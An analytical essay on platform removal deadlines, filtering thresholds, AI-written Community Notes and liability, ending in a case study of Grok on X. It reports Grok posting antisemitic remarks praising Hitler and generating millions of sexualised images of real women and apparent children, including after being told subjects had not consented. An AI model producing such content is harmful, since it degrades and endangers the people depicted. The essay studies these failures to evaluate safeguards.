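Britain's version became law on April 29, 2026. According to a UK government policy paper on the clause, platforms must also remove anything "substantially the same" as the reported image. That should cover a cropped copy, which a search for identical files might miss. The duty extends to search engines, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) adds that executives could go to prison if their company ignores an order from Ofcom to remove such images. In September, Ofcom still had to consult on how its codes of practice should reflect the new deadline.

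Since June 2022, EU law has required platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a public authority, which examines the post before sending the order. Material published for journalism, education, art or research is exempt. The authority must normally explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending its first order.

The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for removing illegal posts. A platform is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of one and fails to act quickly. A complaint counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Platforms therefore have time for difficult cases, but a victim cannot tell when to expect a decision.

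India's new deadlines took effect on February 20, 2026. Platforms previously had 36 hours to obey an order and 24 hours to act on a complaint about sexual images or impersonation.

### X's promise to review complaints

In May, Ofcom (2026) accepted X's commitments to review UK reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X measures both targets over three months and must send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year. X has promised to review reports quickly, not to remove posts quickly. The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* describes the deal as a negotiated commitment, not a settlement, so Ofcom can still act against X under the Online Safety Act.

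X could meet both targets and still leave some reports waiting for days. If it reviewed 85% of reports in four hours each, the other 15% could take an average of 5.7 days.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met the targets in its first quarterly report, but that Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X removes illegal content. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that users seemed to be reposting material after its removal, and that Ofcom will check X's figures with its own tests. X's first report is therefore encouraging about the speed of review, but it gives little information about how many people still see the material.

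### Duties to prevent

| Rule | Content | When the safeguard must work | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on nudification tools | Realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | From the moment a company puts the AI system on the market | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ofcom's measure on intimate images | Known intimate images shared without consent | Before UK users can see a new upload, or as soon as practicable afterwards | 10% of global revenue |
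| Digital Services Act's risk duties | Serious risks on very large platforms | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks | 6% of global turnover |
| India's rule for AI tools | Unlawful AI-made content, including intimate images | When a user tries to create or share it | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

All of these duties apply even if nobody complains. The EU's ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, covers tools designed to undress people in photographs as well as ordinary image generators. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers a system if such images are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without adequate safeguards. Because the ban applies to the system rather than to individual posts, an operator could break it even if users kept every image private, and could not comply just by deleting images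 later.

It is less clear which safeguards are good enough. Orrick summarises the requirement as "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards", while Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* refers to "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Neither law firm's wording specifies a filter or an acceptable error rate. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices do not cover the new bans.

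"Reproducible" suggests that one freak image would not be enough, but a prompt that works repeatedly would be. Between those cases, a regulator has to decide how many failures to tolerate. OpenAI's filters for Sora missed 1.6% of unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness. At that rate, 1,600 of every 100,000 such videos would reach users. The operator could call its filter effective because it blocked 98.4% of them, but the people depicted in the rest would probably not consider it effective.

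The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that operators should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks a system that has appropriate safeguards. Making the ban depend on safeguards partly addresses this concern. The digital rights group EDRi objected mainly to the procedure. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushed the bans through an amendment meant for other purposes, although the AI Act already had a process for adding prohibitions.

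The EU's Digital Services Act, which predates the ban, requires very large platforms to identify and reduce serious risks from their services. But according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. Vergnolle questions whether adding another law is better than enforcing the Act.

In the United States, a legal duty to prevent harmful output faces the same constitutional obstacles that ended Pennsylvania's website blocking. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick condemned both the tools and Grok but thought xAI had a good case because he considered the law far too broad.

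### Ofcom's rules for matching known images

Ofcom's measure relies on hashes, which are fingerprints of known images. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that platforms use a database at least as good as StopNCII, which holds hashes that victims have submitted. A perceptual hash can match an altered copy, while a cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out which services should do this. They include high-risk services that specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Large services should do it even if their risk is only medium. A platform may use another method if it can prove it works equally well.

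The code has more safeguards against over-blocking than the deadline laws do. The platform must consider what share of its matches are false positives, have people check some of the matches, and review the balance between precision and recall every six months. It must also record in writing how it chose that balance. If an image matches a hash that nobody has verified, and that hash has never produced a match before, the platform must review the image instead of deleting it automatically.

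The measure took effect on September 30, 2026. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were installing StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked all visitors from the UK, which also cuts them off from the sites' lawful content.

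David Wright, whose charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, explains that people can create a hash of an image on their own device before anyone shares it (quoted in Ofcom, 2026). But they cannot hash a picture that a bot has not generated yet, and Content ID's reference files have the same limitation. British lawmakers have gone beyond matching by making it a crime to make or supply AI tools for creating intimate images.

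### The Avia ruling

The main objection to short deadlines is that platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe. France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, accepted this argument in 2020 when it considered the Avia law, named after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. The law would have given large platforms 24 hours after a user's complaint to remove clearly illegal hateful or sexual content, and websites one hour after an official demand to remove terrorist or child abuse material. A single failure could have brought a €250,000 fine.

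The Council struck down both deadlines. Under the 24-hour rule, a platform would have had to assess every complaint without a judge's help, even when there were many complaints or the answer depended on context. Because a platform could be punished for its first mistake, the Council thought platforms would be tempted to delete whatever people reported. Under the one-hour rule, officials alone would have decided what was illegal, and a website could not have got a court ruling before it had to obey.

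A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation could be. Let *p* be the probability that a reported post is illegal, *F* the fine for wrongly leaving it up and *L* the business a platform loses by wrongly deleting it. If there is no time to investigate, deletion is cheaper whenever

*p* > *L* / (*F* + *L*).

With *F* at €250,000 and *L* at €10, the platform should delete any post with more than a 0.004% chance of being illegal. Even if the authorities fined only one failure in 1,000, the threshold would be about 4%, so the platform would still delete posts it thought 95% likely to be lawful.

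Evidence that real deadlines have this effect is mixed. In 2023, German law gave large platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts after a complaint. In that summer's audit, Germany had the largest share of vanished comments on YouTube, as the objection predicts, but not on Facebook. The counts include any comments that people deleted themselves.

### Cases that need less judgment

Supporters of deadlines can reply that some decisions are easy. A known image of child sexual abuse is illegal in almost any context, so a platform that finds a match gains little from taking another day to decide. This argument is weaker for terrorist content, because a reporter and a terrorist sympathizer may post the same footage.

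A reviewer can see that a picture shows a naked person but not whether that person agreed to its publication. The Take It Down Act therefore relies on the complainant's statement, and a false statement could get a lawful picture removed. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object, and it protects platforms that delete lawful material in good faith. But an abusive image left up for two days usually does far more harm than the temporary loss of a lawful one, so fast removal by default is easier to defend for intimate images than for political speech.

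A deadline can also be fairer if an authority judges the content first and a court can quickly correct that judgment. In 2022 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law implementing the EU's one-hour rule. The law lets a platform challenge an order before a court, which must rule within 72 hours. One hour is apparently not too short in itself if the authority must apply a precise definition and justify each order.

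### How a removal deadline leads to filtering

A removal deadline that starts with a complaint cannot prevent the views that came before it. Suppose a woman finds and reports a fake nude picture of herself 12 hours after a bot posted it in a feed where views have an 80-minute half-life. By then, 99.8% of the views have happened, so shortening the deadline from 48 hours to two could prevent at most the other 0.2%. On a video site with YouTube's half-life of 8.8 days, removal 48 hours after the same complaint would prevent 82% of views, and removal after two hours would prevent 96%. A deadline that starts with an official order has the same weakness, because someone has to find and assess the post before the deadline starts to run. The time before the deadline starts probably accounts for much of the delay in the EU's records.

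A very short deadline can still change what happens before publication, because meeting it with human reviewers is expensive. Suppose a platform normally gets 20 complaints an hour, each taking five minutes to review, and a faulty bot causes 200 more all at once. Two reviewers working through the queue in order would reach all 200 within about eight hours, well inside a 48-hour limit. A two-hour limit would require nine reviewers, and a one-hour limit 17. The platform would need that many on duty day and night, since it can't predict when the next fault will occur.

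The platform can spend less by deleting everything people report, which is the over-removal the French Council feared, or by filtering more material in advance so that fewer complaints arrive. The EU's terrorist content regulation bars authorities from requiring automated tools, but its one-hour removal limit gives companies a reason to use them anyway. Article 17 likewise led to upload filters, although they don't appear in its text.

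Some removal duties also require platforms to filter new uploads. British law requires companies to prevent people from uploading a reported image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). To do that, a platform must compare new uploads with the reported image. The UK government wants platforms to automatically delete every new upload of an image after a victim has reported it once. If the original complaint was false, the system would keep blocking a lawful image until someone corrected the database.

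## Choosing what to hold and what to publish

An operator must install a filter where the law requires one. In other cases, it can compare the expected loss from blocking an output with the expected loss from publishing it and removing it later.

Let *p* be the chance that the output breaks the rules, *H* the harm it would do if it stayed up, *s* the share of that harm done before removal, and *B* the loss from wrongly blocking it. Publishing does harm only if the output breaks the rules, so its expected cost is *psH*. Blocking does harm only if the output is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when *psH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

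*p* > *B* / (*B* + *sH*).

The table sets *H* at 100 and *B* at 1, and assumes that harm grows in proportion to views.

| *s* | A case that would produce it | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removal comes after everyone has seen the post | 1% |
| 0.4 | Removal after an hour, where views have an 80-minute half-life | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | Removal after 16 hours, where views have a half-life of 8.8 days | 17% |

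In the earlier example with one violation per thousand outputs, 8.7% of the outputs the filter flagged broke the rules. If *s* is 0.4, the operator should block everything the filter flags, even though most of those blocks will be wrong. If *s* is 0.05, the operator should publish the same outputs and rely on removal.

The operator should average *s* over all violations, including those nobody finds. If it removes half of the violations after 5% of their harm has occurred and never notices the rest, *s* is 0.525, and the threshold falls from 17% to 1.9%.

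### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that legitimate outputs stay up once published. If moderators immediately and wrongly remove a share *w* of them, the expected benefit of publishing falls by (1 − *p*)*wB*, and the threshold becomes (1 − *w*)*B* / ((1 − *w*)*B* + *sH*). With *w* at 20%, the threshold falls only from 17% to 14%.

The cost of human review matters more. Suppose a reviewer is always right, causes no harmful delay and costs 0.1, a tenth of the loss from a wrongful block. With *s* at 0.4, review has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 0.25% and 90%. Publishing is better below that range, and blocking is better above it. Real reviewers make mistakes, however. Moderators who approve posts in advance also still have to look at the abuse, as Schluger and colleagues point out.

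An operator rarely knows *p* exactly. If it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, it can use the average of 3% for a single output, because both expected costs change in proportion to *p*. A filter's score of 0.03 does not necessarily mean a 3% chance of a violation, so the operator has to check this by auditing a sample.

Under the rule, many small benefits can also outweigh one severe harm. With these numbers, saving 101 jokes would justify one injury counted as a harm of 100. Some operators will reject that trade for irreversible harms and block anything above a fixed *p*, whatever the value of *B*. For such harms, *s* may also be close to 1 however fast the operator removes the output, because copies survive.

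### An image, an accusation and a joke

The values in the next table are invented, but they show how the threshold depends on the type of output.

| Output | *H* | *B* | *s* | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised image of a real person | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Claim that a private person committed a crime | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| Claim that a minister took a bribe | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 50% |
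| Rude joke | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 56% |

For the sexualised image, the exact values hardly matter, because even if *B* were ten times as high, the threshold would be only about 1%. The operator should therefore refuse such requests unless it has good evidence of consent. In the EU, the ban on nudification tools applies whatever the threshold.

Factual claims are harder because a filter can recognise an accusation but usually can't tell whether it is true. The operator has to estimate *p* from evidence, such as whether a reliable source supports the claim. The two thresholds differ mainly because a true report about a minister is much more valuable to the public. The operator can often avoid choosing between holding and publishing the full reply by having the bot answer without the accusation. If leaving it out is a mistake, the reader loses one sentence instead of the whole reply.

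A platform should normally publish a rude joke unless it probably breaks the rules. Even if nobody ever removed the joke, the threshold for holding it would be 33%. But *H* is higher if the bot has already posted similar jokes about the same person.

### Human approval of AI-written notes

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, offers good evidence on human approval of AI output. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes too, with people still doing the rating. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The general public sees a note only after enough people with different views have rated it helpful.

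Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main calculation. The software models each rating as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If only one political side likes a note, the last term absorbs most of that support. To appear, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and has to pass several other tests.

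The software also pulls *i*ₙ towards zero, as if about nine extra people had given the note no credit. If *k* people rate a note and *r* is their average rating after subtracting the other terms, *i*ₙ is roughly *rk* / (*k* + 9). With ten ratings, *r* has to reach 0.76, but with 50 it has to reach 0.47. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a bad note approved, but it also delays good notes.

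*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the daily number of notes rated helpful grew by 86% in about a year. That figure includes notes written by people, so AI may not explain all the growth. The researchers all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no proposed note from a person and 30% had none from an AI, so each kind of writer covered posts that the other missed.

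Independent studies disagree about whether AI or human notes win approval more often. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined data from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 18.0% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. They found that 13.07% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

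Timing probably explains much of the second result. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so human notes usually came first and received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. The share of notes that win approval is therefore a poor measure of quality, because it also depends on which posts a writer gets and how early the note appears.

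Approving notes takes volunteers a lot of work. R Street calculated that volunteers supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that reached the public and 908 for each human-written one. If each rating takes 30 seconds, 304 ratings take about two and a half hours. Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision.

It is also slow. AI notes that received a verdict got it after a median of six hours. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours between a post and the appearance of a note, and earlier studies in which about 80% of the post's engagement had already happened by then.

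Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as that for several notes X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each political side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule approved 75.4% of the notes X had approved, typically 0.9 hours sooner, and added 35,945 others. Raters found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. An operator could approve drafts the same way, by comparing them with drafts it has already published, but saving an hour would not make this process fast enough for conversation.

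Waiting is tolerable for notes because nobody has asked a particular writer for an answer, as people do when they tag Grok.

### Short holds, small audiences and rate limits

Community Notes also holds a note briefly after it passes every test, before showing it to the public. A hold is useful only if the operator can learn something during it. A bot that held its replies for two minutes could compare them with each other. If 50 drafts accused the same person of a crime, software could stop them all before anyone read one.

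A platform can also show an output to a small audience first and release it more widely if nobody objects. This works best for posts that will reach many people. If one viewer in 200 reports a violation, a trial audience of 500 would produce at least one report 92% of the time, while a reply with 50 viewers would produce one 22% of the time. A trial audience is a bad idea for intimate images, since one viewer can save a copy and the first viewers may include people who know the victim.

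Rate limits reduce the damage a faulty bot can do before anyone notices. Miller and colleagues describe limits that depend on the quality of a writer's past notes. A new AI writer first submits test notes, and software checks the latest 50 for working links, abusive language and signs of opinion. After that, the daily quota depends on the writer's hit rate, which is helpful notes minus unhelpful notes, divided by all the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

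A quota like this would suit an agent that chooses its own subjects, because the agent can save its posts for the most useful ones. It would suit a public chatbot less well, because users who arrived after the bot reached its limit would get no answer, even to harmless questions.

### Correcting a post instead of deleting it

With a correction, the legitimate parts of a post stay up and readers learn what was wrong. People who shared the original might not learn of the error from deletion alone, but the operator can send them the correction. Studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But if 80% of the sharing has already happened, a correction that halves the rest prevents only 10% of the total, while deletion would prevent 20%.

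The economists Kominers and Shapiro (2026) identify a more basic limit in *Robust Content Moderation*. In their model, a sender transmits a message, a moderator can block, flag or alter it, and a receiver decides how to act. They call moderation robustly effective if the receiver cannot restore the original outcome by responding differently. They prove that moderation can meet this test only if it removes information.

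If the receiver can reconstruct the original message from the moderated one, perhaps by ignoring a warning label, they can do whatever they would have done without moderation. For example, adding a warning to bomb-making instructions doesn't prevent the receiver from following them, but withholding the instructions does.

The result assumes receivers may respond however they like, and it matters most when they don't trust the moderator. If they believe the moderator knows something they don't, a correction can change what they do. The model also concerns people's actions, not the content they see. Kominers and Shapiro note that limits on adult content or harassment can therefore achieve their aim without removing information.

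Much of the harm from a sexualised image comes from people seeing it, so the operator needs to stop showing it whether or not it contains information. The test for robust effectiveness is so demanding that even blocking a false accusation fails it if the bot invented the claim. An invented claim contains no information about what the person did, so in theory a reader could treat the person as guilty without seeing the post. Few people would, so blocking still protects the person in practice.

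The fall in resharing after notes appear also shows that many readers respond to corrections. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that corrections cannot guarantee a result against readers determined to ignore them. The theorem supports early blocking more than late removal, because the moderator in the model acts before the receiver sees anything, while late removal cannot take information back from people who have already read it.

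Blocking has drawbacks in Kominers and Shapiro's model too. If the same chemistry helps people make both bombs and fertiliser, removing information about it prevents both. They also consider senders who disguise their messages and receivers who look elsewhere. The moderator then has to remove the information in every form, which is harder with AI models that can write in code. But a developer may be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of an AI model, which nobody can do with a human sender.

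### When one bad post predicts the next

The decision rule treats each output separately, but a bot's errors are often correlated because every post comes from the same model and instructions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a bot has a fault today. A faulty bot breaks the rules in half its posts, and a healthy one in 0.1%. Before anyone has checked a post, the chance that the next one is a violation is about 0.6%. If a reviewer then checks one post at random and finds a violation, the chance of a fault rises to

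(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 83%,

and the chance that the next post is a violation rises to about 42%.

If the bot would publish 100 more posts in the next hour, and *H* is 100, *B* is 1 and *s* is 0.4, removing the bad ones individually has an expected loss of about 1,670, compared with about 58 for pausing the account. When many unrelated people write the posts, one violation is much weaker evidence about the next post, so removing posts individually makes more sense.

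An automatic stop can act before a reviewer is available. For example, Miller and colleagues built software that checks each note's ratings every 60 seconds and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. An operator could similarly pause a whole account when complaints per view rise well above their usual rate.

A single complaint should not trigger a pause, because even a bot that works well will produce some violations in a million outputs. Complaints can also be unfair. Laprevotte cites evidence that contributors disproportionately flag content they disagree with, and simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. A sensible compromise is to pause the bot automatically for a short time, then have a person decide whether to extend the pause. If only one function is faulty, such as image editing, the operator can stop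 that function and leave the rest running.

Some correlated errors will not cause a sudden rise in complaints. Raters marked Li and Bakker's AI notes as unnecessary more often than human-written ones, often because the AI writer had mistaken jokes, satire or opinions for false claims. A filter with the same weakness would overestimate *p* for many rude jokes, and the operator would need to correct the filter rather than review the jokes one by one.

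Approving outputs one at a time can also miss a bias across the collection. In May 2026, the news outlet Indicator reported that a few bot operators had gained much of the influence over Community Notes, and that the languages and topics their bots covered reflected how the operators had set them up. The bots could neglect a whole subject even if every note they wrote was accurate and helpful.

### Safety rules beforehand and damages afterwards

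An operator that applies the decision rule may count only the harm it expects to pay for. If *H* is 100 but victims have only a 10% chance of successfully suing, the operator may treat *H* as 10. With *s* at 0.4, its threshold rises from 2.4% to 20%, and it publishes many outputs that it should have blocked.

This is a standard problem in the economics of accidents. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety rules that apply in advance with liability for harm afterwards. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

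Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out the trade-off formally. A company can spend more on precautions to make an accident less likely. If an accident would cause harm *h*, the company has assets *y*, and the chance of a lawsuit is *q*, then liability leads the company to minimise

cost of precautions + chance of an accident × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

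The company takes too little care if *q* is below 1 or *h* exceeds *y*. A regulator can require more care, but in the model it knows only the range of risks across companies, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard suits a company with average risk. It might be too strict for an AI bot that suggests recipes and too lax for one that edits photographs of strangers.

In the model, combining regulation with liability is best unless liability is either perfect or very weak. Regulation sets a minimum, and liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to do more. The minimum can usually be lower than it would be without liability. A law could therefore require a basic filter for every public image tool and make the operators of riskier tools pay for harm that better precautions would have prevented.

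The model assumes that companies are risk-neutral, differ only in how much harm they might do, and know how much that is. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not, which strengthens the case for regulation when the companies underestimate the danger. The extension could apply to AI if a regulator saw incident reports from many operators.

A more serious problem with applying Shavell's model to AI filters is that it assumes companies bear the whole cost of their precautions. An AI operator does not bear all the harm from a wrongful block, so heavier liability could make it block too much, as Pennsylvania's internet providers did. A legislator who wanted to use the model would also need to give operators a reason to avoid wrongful blocks, for instance by penalising high over-blocking rates.

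## Judging a live system: Grok on X, 2025 to 2026

Grok's public account on X failed on a large scale twice, with text in July 2025 and with pictures the following winter. Both times its developer, xAI, deleted posts and changed what Grok could publish. The episodes allow a rough, uncontrolled comparison of removal and prevention on one system.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok answered users on X with antisemitic remarks, some praising Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted posts, paused Grok's text replies the same day and said it had acted to ban hate speech before publication. Four days later it apologised, saying that a change to the software around Grok's account, not to the language model itself, had caused the remarks and had been active for 16 hours.

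In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI blamed instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok therefore tended to copy the extremism in a thread. This explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own, and no outsider appears to have counted the posts or how often they were viewed.

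If Grok had posted at a steady rate for those 16 hours and xAI had deleted everything at the end, about 88% of the views would have happened before the deletion, assuming the 80-minute half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues measured. The pause probably did more good than the deletions because it stopped new posts, though it also briefly stopped every harmless text reply.

The promised ban covered hate speech. It did nothing about altered photographs, which caused the next failure less than six months later.

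### Millions of altered photographs

On December 29, 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public threads.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated the scale in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, made a separate estimate.

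| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days from December 31 | 11 days from December 29 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted sorting |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
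| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The totals differ mainly because they cover different people. CCDH's estimate for women alone was almost two million, as The Independent reports, or about 43% of Grok's images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes a third count, covering more than 20,000 images. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which again comes to about 43%. Because the three counts are so close, a fault in one group's method is unlikely to explain the result.

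Sampling error is a minor problem for the 65% figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of 20,000 images, and a random sample of that size should be accurate to within 0.7 percentage points.

The definition of a sexualized image matters much more. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people Grok had invented. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk apparently did. Neither total is therefore a count of images that broke a law or rule, although the number of violations could still be very large.

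CCDH also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaling that count up to 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen that range. The 23,000 figure is the middle of the range and relies on CCDH's own definition of a sexualised image, not a legal one, so it does not support Vergnolle's statement that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

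Nobody has published an estimate of how many people saw the images. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach few readers, so most of these images may have had small audiences. But a picture seen by only 20 people can still do serious harm if they include classmates of the person in it.

### Removing the images one at a time

On January 5, a woman posted that she had not given permission for a sexualised picture of her and demanded that it be deleted immediately. X could hardly have found every such picture by hand, because Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day. Looking at each for ten seconds would have taken about 1,360 hours a day, or 170 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

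The best evidence on how well removal worked comes from CCDH's sample. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in it were still accessible on X on January 15. That is about 29 of 101 images, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 38%. The figure covers only images of children, and the share for adults could have been higher, since platforms usually treat images of children as the most urgent.

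By then, the surviving images had been public for at least six days. At an 80-minute half-life, almost everyone who would ever see them already had. Deleting an image after a week would still have prevented about a sixth of the reactions to it, according to Schneider and Rizoiu's formula, which allows for late readers.

The other 71% are harder to assess, because CCDH checked whether the images were accessible, not when they had disappeared. X could have removed them within minutes or after ten days. Removal after an hour would have prevented 59% of the views, but removal after a day would have prevented almost none.

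CCDH also found that some images still opened through their direct links after X had removed the posts. A post and its image are separate files, so deleting the post does not necessarily delete the image. X could fix this more easily than it could remove copies on other websites, because it controlled both files.

### A paywall and then a rule about content

X introduced two restrictions on Grok while it was still removing images.

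| Measure | Date | What it stopped | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing posts | Throughout | Further views of the images X removed | New images, and some old ones through direct links |
| Limiting image tools to paying users | January 8 or 9 | All requests from other users, harmless or not | Any request from a paying user |
| Barring pictures of real people in revealing clothing | January 14 | Most requests for bikinis | Similar clothing, and Grok's app and website |

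Conger and colleagues date the paywall to January 8, while Engadget and The Independent give January 9. According to Conger and colleagues, the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. But it may not have caused the whole drop, because by then governments had threatened X with investigations, the press had covered the scandal for days, and some users may have lost interest.

A paywall blocks free users' requests regardless of what they ask for. A free user couldn't turn a photograph of a dog into a cartoon, while a subscriber could still ask for a sexualised picture of a stranger. For free users, the over-blocking rate was 100%. If they had been requesting the same mix of images as everyone else, and CCDH's figure of 65% sexualised is right, about 35% of the images the paywall blocked were not sexualised.

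The paywall was still better than doing nothing. So many of Grok's images were sexualised that, even if only one in seven of those had broken the rules, blocking images without any filter would have been correct about 9% of the time.

X could have paused the feature for everyone, as xAI had paused Grok's text replies in July. With the invented values used earlier for a sexualised picture of a real person, blocking an image is better than publishing it once the chance of a violation exceeds 0.1%. Even if only one in a hundred of the sexualised images showed a real person who had not consented, 0.65% of Grok's images would have been violations. A complete pause would therefore have been better until xAI had a more precise filter.

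The timing of the pause would also have mattered. At the average rate, a pause after 16 hours would have limited Grok to about 130,000 sexualised images of women, instead of the 1.8 million it posted in nine days. X may have had a commercial reason to wait. On January 6, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

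The January 14 rule was the first of these measures to depend on what a user requested. X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Reading the rule literally would produce that result. A rule against sexualising people without their consent would have covered more of the harm, but it would have been harder to apply with a filter.

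The restriction also applied only on X. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private. A user could save a picture there and upload it to X, which would have to detect it like any other upload. The companies had the same owner, so nothing obvious prevented them from applying one rule everywhere.

In later tests, Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented, Reuters reported, according to The News International. Users can easily lie about having consent, but here they said there was none, so a prompt filter could have blocked these requests from their wording alone. The tests show that the safeguards could fail in easy cases, but not how often they failed in ordinary use.

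In January, a group of state attorneys general proposed a different kind of check. Their letter, summarised in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, asked xAI to let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Software could enforce that choice without judging whether a picture is sexual. The setting would not help a woman whose photograph somebody else had uploaded, and it would block harmless jokes if most people left editing switched off.

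### Harmless requests that nobody counted

The evidence on Grok's images concerns missed violations, and no one has published how many acceptable requests X refused after January 14. A swimwear designer might want to see a design on a photograph of a consenting model, and a cartoonist might want to put a minister on a beach. X's rule, as worded, covers both requests. Any record of such refusals is probably only in xAI's logs.

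The measures cannot be fully compared without an over-blocking rate. The content rule looks better than the paywall because it still allowed free-standing harmless uses such as cartoons, at least for subscribers. But it may have been worse for people with a legitimate reason to show skin, who could avoid the earlier limit by paying. Without that rate, nobody can tell how large this group was.

Grok's record with text shows why one error rate is not enough to judge a live system. Grok models refused none of the lawful political requests in the main comparisons by The Future of Free Speech and the Oversight Board. Those audits used different versions of Grok and did not test image editing, so they do not contradict the findings about images. They suggest that a developer can score perfectly on a test of over-blocking and still run a public tool with very weak safeguards.

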